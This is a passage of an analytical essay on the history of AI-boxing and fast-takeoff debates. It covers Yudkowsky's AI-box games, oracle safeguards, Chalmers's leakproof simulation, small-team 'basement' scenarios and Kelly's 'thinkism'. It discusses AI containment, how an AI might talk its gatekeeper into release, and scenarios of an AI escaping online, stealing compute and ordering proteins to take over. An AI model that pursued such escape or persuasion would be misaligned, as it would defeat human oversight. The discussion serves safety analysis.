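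Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because readers would say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought that readers who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. To partly make up for the secrecy, another subscriber, Hal Finney, suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. The players could publish that conversation so that everyone would know how firmly the gatekeeper had been committed. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page as a reader's recommendation.

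He also had a policy of accepting as gatekeepers only people who advocated a box for a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine how one would persuade them to let it out. Word spread, and in 2004 or 2005 people began offering him up to $5,000 if he could talk his way out, according to the web page *AI-Box Experiment*. He then played three more games. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he was released in three of his five games overall, so only one of the three later gatekeepers let him out.

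Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games under different conditions, which LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* compares with Yudkowsky's.

| AI player | Games | Choice of gatekeepers | Time | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | they approached him | at least two hours | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | they approached him | at least two hours | 1 |
| Corwin | 26 | he approached them | no limit | many, but not all |

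Corwin's games are useful because his gatekeepers had not volunteered to be tested. The same LessWrong page lists 2013 posts by a player called Tuxedage. The post titles record one loss in January, two wins in early September and two losses later that month.

Yudkowsky's five games give almost no useful estimate of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if he had picked the gatekeepers at random, three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. But he was answering people who claimed that nothing could persuade them to release the AI, and a single release refutes that claim for the person who made it. More importantly, the player who persuaded them was only a human playing the part of the AI.

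On the other hand, nothing terrible happens when a player gives in. A real gatekeeper might believe the whole world was at risk, and would presumably be harder to persuade. Because the conversations were kept secret, nobody else can judge whether what persuaded the players would also have persuaded someone guarding a real AI. Yudkowsky sometimes called the game an experiment, but he wrote that its results were "strictly anecdotal evidence".

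Memories of the games are not entirely reliable either. Yudkowsky recalls a bet in which the gatekeeper staked $20 and he staked nothing, and says that the gatekeeper paid. This account appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. But according to his 2002 page, Yudkowsky would have paid McFadzean $20 if he had lost their game, and McFadzean, the gatekeeper, risked nothing. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of one of the later games.

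The games had little to do with how an AI becomes superintelligent. The AI player may choose the backstory, including the methods the builders used. For the game to begin, both players have to assume that the sealed box holds an AI that has already passed human ability and is, in the words of the rules, "sufficiently advanced to rewrite its own source code". Someone who first came across Yudkowsky's ideas through the game could easily mistake this premise for a prediction that the takeoff would happen inside the box.

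### "Never be in the bottle"

The day after the announcement, another subscriber, Colin Hales, questioned whether the AI in the game could exist. He wrote that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first place", but asked whether he had missed something.

Yudkowsky answered, "I mostly agree". He added that some people would still argue for using a sealed laboratory as a larger box, or for training the AI with "outside exposure" and boxing it afterwards. He wrote that all of this would be irrelevant if one could clearly show that humans cannot keep the AI in.

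Hales may have meant that an AI sealed in from the start would never learn enough about people to persuade them, so one that could persuade them must have spent time outside. Or he may have meant that an AI clever enough to persuade people would never have let anyone lock it up. Yudkowsky's answer fits the first meaning better, because both of his additions, a whole laboratory and a period of training in the outside world, give the AI more to learn from before or during its confinement.

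On that reading, the exchange is good evidence about isolation. Yudkowsky had just spent months arguing about boxed superintelligences, and Hales had given him a clear opening to say that a mind could work out human psychology from inside the box, but he didn't say so. He treated the box as something other people wanted, and he mentioned outside training as a way to get an AI worth worrying about into a box. Still, this was a short, friendly email, and the word "mostly" leaves room for exceptions. It also doesn't cover Yudkowsky's later thoughts on how much a sealed mind could learn.

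### Oracles

Academic researchers began studying the box about ten years later. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford wrote about "oracle" AI in their 2012 paper "Thinking Inside the Box". An oracle is a confined AI that only answers questions. It has no physical means of acting on the world, and people communicate with it by text. Good had used the same word for his machines in 1962, although he expected them to do more than answer questions.

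The shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns against considering a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is in a box, and cites Yudkowsky's games as evidence. It then gives several reasons for using a box anyway, including that an imperfect precaution is better than none and that a good physical box at least keeps the AI away from factories and machine tools.

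A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts by itself. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and nationalists would each want to give an independent AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A full account of anyone's values would be very long, and an account of a safe oracle much shorter. This is only a rough guide, since words such as "accurately" and "stay" may need long definitions. The paper acknowledges this difficulty when it discusses how hard it would be to define space, time and the oracle itself in terms a machine could use.

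Builders can add other safeguards to a box. They could bury the AI in a concrete bunker, restrict its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or erase its memory after each session. They could put the same question to several different oracles that have no contact with one another, since a lie would work only if all of them told the same one. They could also ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. If a thousand randomly chosen answers were all right, the builders could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in a thousand of all the answers were wrong. This would be reassuring about ordinary mistakes but less so about a single disastrous answer, and it would give no direct evidence about questions too hard for people to check.

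Some of these safeguards would also stop the AI from improving itself. An oracle that loses everything after each session cannot build on earlier sessions. Its makers might still improve it between sessions, but those improvements would come from people outside the box.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom take no position on whether a superintelligence is likely. They mention Good's intelligence explosion but don't rely on it, because how fast researchers think may not be the main factor in how fast computers improve. They expect an AI to have advantages such as faster hardware from outside, very large stores of data, and the ability to run many copies. An AI sealed on a single machine would lack at least some of these. They considered a box worth having, and their argument doesn't require a takeoff inside it.

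### The leakproof singularity

In a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, the philosopher David Chalmers came closer than any of these other writers to putting the intelligence explosion itself inside the box. He thought that programming a human-level AI directly would be very hard and that copying a human brain would not lead much further. He said the most promising method was simulated evolution, in which people would put programs into a virtual world, select the most intelligent ones and repeat the process over many generations.

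According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), once the AIs were as intelligent as people, they would build more intelligent AIs inside their own simulated world, and so go through a digital singularity of their own. A chain reaction would quickly lead to an intelligence far beyond anything human, unless one of the AIs decided that making a more intelligent successor was a bad idea. A live report in The New Atlantis gave a more cautious account, in which Chalmers said that above-human intelligence, if it arrived, would probably do so in a simulated world and not in a robot, and that people could monitor the new minds and terminate undesirable ones.

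In *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, the technology writer David Wood (2009) lists four rules from a talk by Chalmers for what Chalmers called a "leakproof singularity". People should create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the pill that shows the hero of the film *The Matrix* that his world is a simulation), allow no external input, and go slowly. People could watch what happened inside, but the AIs must not learn how people reacted. Wood understood Chalmers to be recommending this as the most plausible and safest route to superintelligence.

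*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) is more careful than the talk, from which a listener could reasonably have concluded that Chalmers wanted an intelligence explosion in a sealed simulation. The paper begins with the practical problem that people will want to check whether an AI is harmless before they give it access to the world. A virtual world would let them do so. Chalmers describes the leakproof version as an ideal and says that "in principle" there might be many cycles of improvement within it, which would end in a superintelligence. People would then study the result and decide whether to let it out.

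Chalmers drops the ideal of a truly leakproof singularity almost at once. He calls it "impossible, or at least pointless", because people have to observe the AI to get any use out of it, and what they observe affects them. To have any hope of containing a superintelligence, they would also have to keep information about themselves out of the simulated world. But they designed that world, and its design would contain clues about them. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

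He ultimately recommends a virtual world for the early stages, when AI is at or just above the human level. He thinks this would almost certainly be safer than giving the AI a body, though not foolproof. He then lists some disadvantages that bear directly on FOOM. The AI can run only as fast as the computer that simulates its world, which limits any self-improvement there. Simulating a whole physical world in detail, along with the brains of its inhabitants, would take enormous computing power.

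A design that needs less computing power would give the simulated world simple physics and run the AIs as separate programs. The AIs would then have trouble improving themselves, because their brains would not be anywhere in their world. Chalmers remarks that they would probably become dualists, believing like Descartes that mind and matter are separate. They might build computers inside their world and create new AIs on those, but that would bring back the limits of the first design. Otherwise, the builders would have to give the AIs special access to their own workings before they could improve themselves.

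Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion in a virtual world might be limited, at least in the near future, and that this "may not be a bad thing". People could examine the early AIs without worrying about an explosion. If they disliked what they found, they could slow the simulation down and work on something else, though turning it off might amount to genocide if the AIs were conscious. If they liked what they found and wanted the AIs to improve further, they could first allow limited communication and later connect the AIs to the physical world and "their own code".

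In the paper, Chalmers raises the possibility of an explosion inside a sealed simulation but rejects it as unattainable. He recommends simulations partly because they would hold an explosion back, and in his plan people open the box before the serious self-improvement starts. The paper's list of maxims includes his fourth rule from 2009, to go slowly, and changes "no external input" to "minimize input".

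Chalmers also had a much slower process in mind than FOOM. In a later reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity*, he explained that the argument allowed roughly centuries for human-level AI to arrive. The next two steps, to slightly superhuman AI and then to far superhuman AI, would each come "within decades", though he said that tighter readings were possible.

Even in the ideal version, the AIs would have a whole world to explore, with other AIs in it, and people would choose which of them survived. They would lack knowledge of humans but have plenty of other data, and their builders would have to supply enormous computing power to keep that world running.

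Some of the best objections to the talk came from readers of Wood's blog. Martin Budden found the idea of caging an intelligent being repugnant, and doubted that anyone could build a simulation without leaks. He also thought intelligence would evolve faster in contact with the real world. An AI that grew up without people might be too alien to talk to, and would probably see them as its jailers. A commenter called gwern expected that a virtual world able to produce an AI would need constant data and maintenance from outside, because much simpler computer systems already keep their administrators busy. If gwern was right, the leakproof world could not stay isolated long enough to serve its purpose.

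Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated the leakproof idea as an engineering problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he formally defined the "AI confinement problem", reviewed existing solutions and their weaknesses, and proposed a more secure procedure. He said only that it "might delay" the harmful effects of a singularity while people benefited from the superintelligence. Butler Lampson had raised a similar problem in computer security in 1973, when he asked how to stop a program from leaking the information its user gives it.

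Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but doubted its conclusion that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to think it was benign. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined superhuman AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one was benign. Feynman had made a similar point in 2001, that a jail needs a way of letting the prisoner out, but he was worried about pressure from the jailer's own friends and customers rather than about rival builders.

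### What developers did

Sceptics used to assure Yudkowsky that no one would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* discusses that argument, answers the question in its title with "They won't," and calls the idea of developers trying to box an advanced AI "quaint". Developers train their models on machines connected to the internet, even if the models cannot browse it during training. They then let the models run programs, search the web and read people's email and calendars, because customers pay for AI that can do these things.

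Feynman had expected the pressure to release a sealed AI to come from people who had seen what it could do. But hardly any AI was sealed in the first place, because companies connected their models to the outside world while these were still well short of superintelligence. Vinge's point about competition explains this better, since a company that kept its model sealed would have had less to sell than its rivals.

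The page also argues that a box could not have worked. Its example is an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is supposed to turn its advice into new technology. If Alice carries out instructions that she doesn't understand, the AI is in effect acting through her. An AI that cannot affect the world at all is safe but useless, and any use of it gives up some of that safety. This is too strong as a general rule, because people can check some answers without trusting their source. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, for instance. The argument is much more convincing for a new drug or machine whose workings nobody understands.

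Critics of the box were mostly talking about superintelligence. The second speaker in Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue accepted that a box might work for a less intelligent AI, and Chalmers recommended one for the early stages. Their arguments therefore gave little reason to leave weaker models unconfined.

Some people in the industry still support the simulated world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the same online material, says the idea comes up too often, including from people high up in AI companies. It argues that an intelligent AI would easily tell an artificial environment from the real world.

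Developers still restrict their models in some ways. For example, they sometimes limit what a model's programs can do, though *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* reports that these limits regularly fail.

Limits like these are boxes in the ordinary safety sense. They do not remove what a model has already learned from the huge amount of human writing in its training data. Developers who add them to a trained model have exposed it to outside information first and restricted it afterwards, the order Yudkowsky mentioned to Hales in 2002.

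## A small team with little hardware

People often use the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" as shorthand for the whole FOOM scenario. The box in this phrase is just a computer, not the sealed hardware of the AI-box games. The phrase suggests that the builders would need only a few people, a spare room and a machine that others could also buy.

The earliest known use of the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" is from a 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said that someone else had once used it for the scenario he and his colleagues tended to picture. He said he loved the phrase, "so I stole it", but didn't say from whom.

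In his version, a team much like the AI projects of the day finds some deep new insights and combines them with other scientists' published work. The team goes down into its basement for a while and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson took up the phrase at once but described something more extreme, a machine that starts out knowing almost nothing and soon outcompetes the rest of the world. He compared this to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology on an island with a couple of helpers.

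In Yudkowsky's scenario, the team works in a basement with an internet connection. Once the team has built the AI, he said, it "goes out and sucks a lot of information off the Internet". If it works well enough, it can buy or steal computing power from large clusters. It can also email DNA sequences to companies that send back the matching proteins within 72 hours.

He said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. When someone asked whether the team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world, he agreed, and joked that they were "not planning to have any windows in the basement".

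He was less definite about the size of the machine. At one point he held up a laptop to compare its speed with the brain's. At another he spoke of a program that could turn "a modern-day large computing cluster" into a vastly faster producer of knowledge, and such a cluster would be too big for most basements. So in 2011 he was claiming that a small team could succeed with existing hardware, though possibly a lot of it.

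### Why a few insights might be enough

Yudkowsky's confidence in small teams came from a guess about how many insights were missing. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that he thought people needed about ten more to build a mind, each roughly as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He said the number was definitely more than one and probably less than a hundred. He arrived at it by looking over an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences and comparing what researchers understood with what they didn't, and he admitted that this was a matter of intuition. He also argued that the brain's design can't be enormously complicated, because humans have only about thirty thousand genes for the entire body.

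Even if that is right, a short recipe can take a very long time to find. And genes describe the brain before it has learned anything, so a small genome doesn't show that a capable adult mind contains little information.

If only the insight is missing, though, cheap computers help the small team a great deal. This is the argument from hardware overhang. Suppose a human-level AI would need a $100 million machine today, but nobody knows how to write the program. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and someone finds the missing insight in twenty-five years, the price will have halved ten times by then. The machine will cost about $100,000, and thousands of small groups will be able to afford one.

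If researchers find the insight early and then have to wait for faster machines, the first AI will probably belong to a government or a large company, because they can pay for the first machine big enough to run it. Even if the insight comes after machines are fast enough, a large company that learns of it can buy a thousand of the $100,000 machines. The small group therefore has to find the insight before anyone else and keep it secret for a while.

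In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky applied this argument to brain emulations, which are computer models of particular scanned brains. Hanson offered them as a concrete case that fitted many of Yudkowsky's concerns. He explained that an emulation that is almost right is useless, while one that works can do whatever the original person could. If computing is cheap when a group gets the first one working, that group can make a great many copies very fast. Hanson thought it mattered which piece of the technology came last. If the scanner came last, a big consortium would form to pay for the final scan. If the understanding of how to model brain cells came last, the result would be more disruptive, because nobody could predict when it would come. But he thought the whole case relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when everything else was ready.

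Hanson challenged the idea of an overhang more generally in his July 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", reprinted in the collection *Our Future*. He wrote that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation, because good ideas usually exist already but must wait until machines are cheap enough to support them. If this holds for AI, little overhang will build up, and the people with the most expensive machines will usually innovate first.

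### Many small parts

His larger objection would apply even if computers were free. In the 2011 debate, he distinguished a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the particular things it knows and can do, and he thought content mattered far more. He asked the audience to imagine someone who finds New York badly laid out and builds a better-designed city in the desert. He predicted that few people would move there, because what makes a city good is lots of people doing lots of specific things. A box in a basement would have the same lack of content, unless it could somehow inherit what people already know.

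Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small change in design had let humans outcompete every other species. He compared them with chimpanzees, which have nearly the same brain areas and know some things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but don't surpass humans in any science. Hanson agreed that an important change had occurred, but thought it was the ability to pass on culture, and he doubted that there were many more changes like that to find. Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough, because an AI with the right design could get its knowledge from the internet.

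Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about EURISKO. According to Hanson, Lenat himself thought the program stalled because it didn't know very much. Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, which was supposed to hold a vast amount of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that after many years Cyc still didn't seem to work even as well as EURISKO, and he counted this as slight evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson said that Cyc was impressive but apparently still didn't know enough. This defence is weak because it would fit almost any failure, as would Yudkowsky's unknown threshold for FOOM.

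The 2014 post responded to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book of that year. As *Our Future* quotes him, Bostrom thought that a fast or medium takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, and that without extensive collaboration beforehand, a single project would probably go through it alone. He compared the project's likely lead over rivals with the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. Hanson presumed that Bostrom had in mind projects with similar budgets and secrecy. If so, Bostrom's project was small only compared with the world, since the American effort to build the first atomic bombs employed more than a hundred thousand people.

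Hanson thought that even a project of that size was too small. He argued that a system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a much better system needs much better versions of most of them. In his time as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He compared imagining a single project inventing superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it by himself. He also noted that a project that keeps its improvements to itself gives up the income from selling them, which leaves it less money to fund its growth.

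Descriptions of the scenario differ widely in what they count as small. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson describes a small team starting with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". A billion dollars would qualify, since it is roughly a hundred-thousandth of annual world output. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critical essay, mentions only "some team" that discovers "the hidden keys of intelligence". Belief in locality requires only that the project be small compared with the world, which is a much weaker claim than that it could fit in a basement.

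### Byrnes's case for the basement

Large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text, have made the stronger claim unpopular. Byrnes defended it in June 2025 in an essay with the old phrase in its title. He expects a small group to take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent almost without warning, but he doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement. He thinks AIs that are good at AI research would only shorten an already very short period.

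In the essay's scenario, LLMs never become superintelligent, however much their makers add to them. Probably in 5 to 25 years, someone discovers a learning method like the one the human brain uses. For a long time it is good only for toy demonstrations, and few people pay attention. Then a small group gets it working properly, and it becomes superintelligent within two years, or possibly within a week. Byrnes doubts that the group will have released a product by then. He mainly expects the AI to escape onto the internet in a world otherwise much like today's.

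Byrnes's main evidence that such a method exists is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. Humans have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, although they did not evolve to do any of these. People can also take up industrial design or learn to steer a new robot without having their brains redesigned.

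There are two further arguments that the new method might need far less computing power. The first is that different algorithms get different amounts of ability out of the same computation, so the known curves for LLMs may not apply to their successor. The second starts from Byrnes's view that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which gives quick results but can't take them beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. That would be hard, but an AI that reached human level this way could keep improving with little extra work.

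Byrnes attaches numbers to most of this.

| | New kind of AI, according to Byrnes | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | 1,000 times less than for LLMs in 2022 | about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 |
| Hardware | something like one gaming graphics chip; in practice perhaps ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip | data centres |
| Length of a training run | perhaps a couple of weeks | – |
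| Work from first clear promise to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | millions of person-years, in the forecast *AI 2027* |

The first row comes to 2 × 10²² operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that, so ten of them would need about two months. Training in a couple of weeks would require a saving closer to four-thousandfold.

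No experiment supports these numbers. Byrnes calls the hardware figure a guess, based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. The figure of 0–30 person-years covers only the last stretch, from the point where the method is already doing impressive things. The team in the basement would be finishing work that a very large scientific community had mostly done. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and he expects the final team to have 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult if it gets stuck.

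Byrnes also answers the objection that somebody would already have found a method this good. He points out that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have come years earlier, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He doesn't expect LLMs to reach superintelligence before the new method does, and thinks they will remain research tools on the level of a search engine. If LLMs do reach it first, a method that needs less hardware may still exist, but it would not produce the first superintelligence.

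### What the commenters said

The longest reply came from a commenter called Ryan, who expected weaker versions of the new method to come before the good one and to first become useful on very large clusters. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with much more hardware would have trained a system that automated big parts of AI research. Ryan also doubted that a simple core leads to quick success. He thought a thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet getting from that core to the current models took many years of research.

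Ryan used Go to question how easy it is to pass human level. He estimated from the published results of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If the same held for general intelligence, a group that reached human level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips to go well past it, or a much longer training run.

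Another commenter argued from evolution, which can build something complicated only through steps that are each useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, twenty separate innovations, and an AI with half of them should already be useful, which would give other people time to notice and catch up. A third reader replied that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, the copy may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed the original gradually. Byrnes accepted that early versions of the AI would work worse, but argued that nobody would be impressed until one did something LLMs couldn't, and that by then the work would be almost finished.

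The disagreement depends mainly on whether half-finished versions of the AI are useful. If they are, companies will buy them and invest, and the small team will have large rivals. Otherwise, the team may have no competitors.

Some readers accepted that better learning methods were possible but not that a small group would find one. One commented on Byrnes's post that only Byrnes's intuition supported his claim that a small, little-noticed group would get there suddenly. Another thought counting operations was misleading because the brain's real strength is moving signals between a huge number of connections. That commenter cited an estimate that matching the brain would take 5,000 modern chips, but the estimate came from OpenAI's o3 model and the commenter hadn't checked it.

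An AI that starts on a small machine also needs a source of improvements. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* guessed that better software alone would give a factor of between 10 and 1,000, after which the AI would have to wait for slow and expensive changes to hardware. Byrnes can accept this kind of limit more easily than Yudkowsky can, because in Byrnes's version most of the gain comes from the discovery humans make at the start.

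### What current systems need

Unlike the AI in the scenario, today's leading systems are built by large teams with a lot of hardware. In 2025 the company xAI said it had trained its model Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Even DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model known for its low cost, took about two months to train on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting those chips at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, and its report lists more than a hundred contributors. The leading AI companies in 2026 employ thousands of people.

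The basic recipe for LLMs has been public for years, and companies still compete by buying more chips and paying large staffs to work out the details. This fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements and a great deal of content much better than the picture of a small team in a basement with ten insights. But Hanson also expected a capable system to need thousands of separately built modules. Instead, one general learning method, applied to much of the internet, has produced systems that can translate, program and do mathematics. That is closer to what Yudkowsky said in 2011 about an AI getting its content online.

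Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, has criticised Yudkowsky's expectation that real AI would probably come from a small group. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Christiano had not listed this expectation as a prediction that had already failed. Christiano used the phrase "improbable and crazy" for the separate idea that a small group could quickly explode and take over the world.

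The cost of LLMs is a poor guide to the cost of an undiscovered method. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM needs, so learning can take far less energy and data, at least in living tissue. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. If someone found a program that learned as efficiently as a brain, a small group could already afford to train it.

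Finding the program may take most of the resources. Another commenter asked why anyone should use a single lifetime as the measure, when evolution had needed immense trial and error to produce the brain. The first commenter replied that evolution seems extremely inefficient, but agreed to give both measures some weight. Neither measure helps much in estimating how many researchers the search would need.

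Today's data centres have also changed who would benefit from a hardware overhang. In the old argument, the spare computing power was on ordinary machines that anyone could buy. Now a few companies own most of the best hardware, and a company with 200,000 chips could run a newly published method on 20,000 times as many chips as a group with ten. Byrnes's small group would therefore need to keep its method secret until the AI was superintelligent, which he thinks it might manage because such cheap research doesn't depend on investors. He also expects the first AI to steal some chips and use them to get better at acquiring more, so even his AI would soon be running on other people's computers.

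## Whether a mind can grow without new data

In December 2008, a reader complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to "sit down in the cellar and think." When someone pointed out that an AI could go online, the reader answered that the internet would give it only knowledge that people already had. The AI could draw many hypotheses from this, the reader argued, but would still have to test them, and some tests need equipment on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky's post supports the other reader, who thought the dispute was over how much observation an AI would need. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump was that people make poor use of the experimental data they already have.

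Turned into an argument against a takeoff in a sealed box, the complaint runs:

1. To far surpass people at almost everything, an AI needs knowledge of the world that people don't have.
2. Such knowledge comes only from observation and experiment.
3. A sealed AI can neither observe the world nor experiment on it.
4. So a sealed AI cannot far surpass people at almost everything.

The first premise is doubtful because some abilities, such as skill at mathematics, may need no new facts. The second is doubtful because an AI might get new knowledge from old observations. The third is true by definition if the AI is completely sealed.

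### Learning from very little

Yudkowsky had already argued that old observations contain far more than people get out of them. *That Alien Message*, a story he posted in May 2008, takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one about every second, and each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record every change as one bit, a single yes-or-no piece of information. The story then goes through these steps:

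1. Within two minutes, people see that the bits come in groups of 32 and that neighbouring groups are much alike. After about four and a half hours, or 512 groups, the sequence roughly repeats, so they lay it out as a grid 512 groups wide.
2. The stars stop after 256 rows. The whole message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which took seven weeks to arrive and would fill half a megabyte.
3. Over the next ten years, two theories survive. One holds that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules.
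4. A second grid arrives. After only 128 bits, people can see that it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and doesn't fit any leading version of the automaton.
5. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

The people in the story also guard against fooling themselves by showing new students only the first 32 rows of a grid, letting them build a theory, and checking it against the other 224.

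Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. He accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so ten bits can at best pick out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Four million bits could in principle distinguish a vast number of hypotheses, although a repetitive message carries much less information than its length suggests. He thought the people in his story were still far below the limit.

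The story illustrates well how to find a hypothesis with few observations, but it is weak evidence because Yudkowsky chose the alien physics and could make it simple enough to guess. The claim about the apple is also only about forming a hypothesis, not confirming it. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion on how an apple falls, while a webcam can hardly measure the fall to one part in a thousand. A superintelligence therefore could not determine from three frames which theory is right, however long it thought about them.

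Real demonstrations have been hard to find. One candidate, discussed in the LessWrong thread *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, was a program that looked for conservation laws in data. A commenter objected that its makers had told it what kind of law to look for, and had picked the situation because that advice would help. Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, agreed that the program did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

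The end of the story counts against the idea that a mind can grow in isolation. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens running our universe as a simulation, so humanity is in the position of a boxed AI. People watch frame after frame for thousands of years before they understand the aliens' first lesson, which is the word for "rock". Later they persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. They send orders to the aliens' laboratories and find somebody to mix the vials that arrive by post. The takeover lasts three alien days, but it depends on a long stream of data and on a whole civilisation's experimental results.

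### Thinkism

In September 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the opposite view its best-known name, "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and answered that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly's main examples were ageing and particle physics. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but someone has to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual speed. Similarly, physicists a thousand times more intelligent would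 still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

Kelly expected machine intelligence to emerge on the internet, probably through Google, so he was not arguing against a sealed AI in particular. In the scenario he quoted and rejected, an AI takes over the world's unused computers within hours, then works out how to design proteins, emails orders to a dozen laboratories and waits two days for the delivery. Kelly argued that even an AI with all these connections would have to wait for its experiments. If he was right, a sealed AI would be much worse off, since it could not run any.

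The protein part of the scenario has partly come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It needed no new experiments, which counts against Kelly, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, divides his argument into two questions: how much data a conclusion needs, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On the first question, it lists discoveries that people could have made much earlier. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and the microscopes that revealed cells came only in the seventeenth century. In such cases people lacked the idea, although anyone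 who had it would still have needed to build the device and test it.

The reply also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. The participants already knew Napoleon's face, and someone who knows 5,000 faces needs only about 12 bits to pick out one of them. They would have learned very little from an equally coarse picture of a stranger. The example suggests that a boxed AI could learn a lot from a few lines from a gatekeeper if its builders had first loaded a large library, but almost nothing otherwise.

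*Think Twice* argues that an AI could run experiments faster, more efficiently or in parallel, and could choose the most useful ones. It might need ten experiments where people need a thousand. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim about speed, but these methods wouldn't help a sealed AI, because they all need laboratories and *Think Twice* itself accepts that science needs experiments.

A later Technium essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that intelligence also needs imagination and perseverance. This weakens Kelly's case, since an AI could have plenty of both. His argument is strongest where the answer depends on a measurement nobody has made.

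### The brain in a jar

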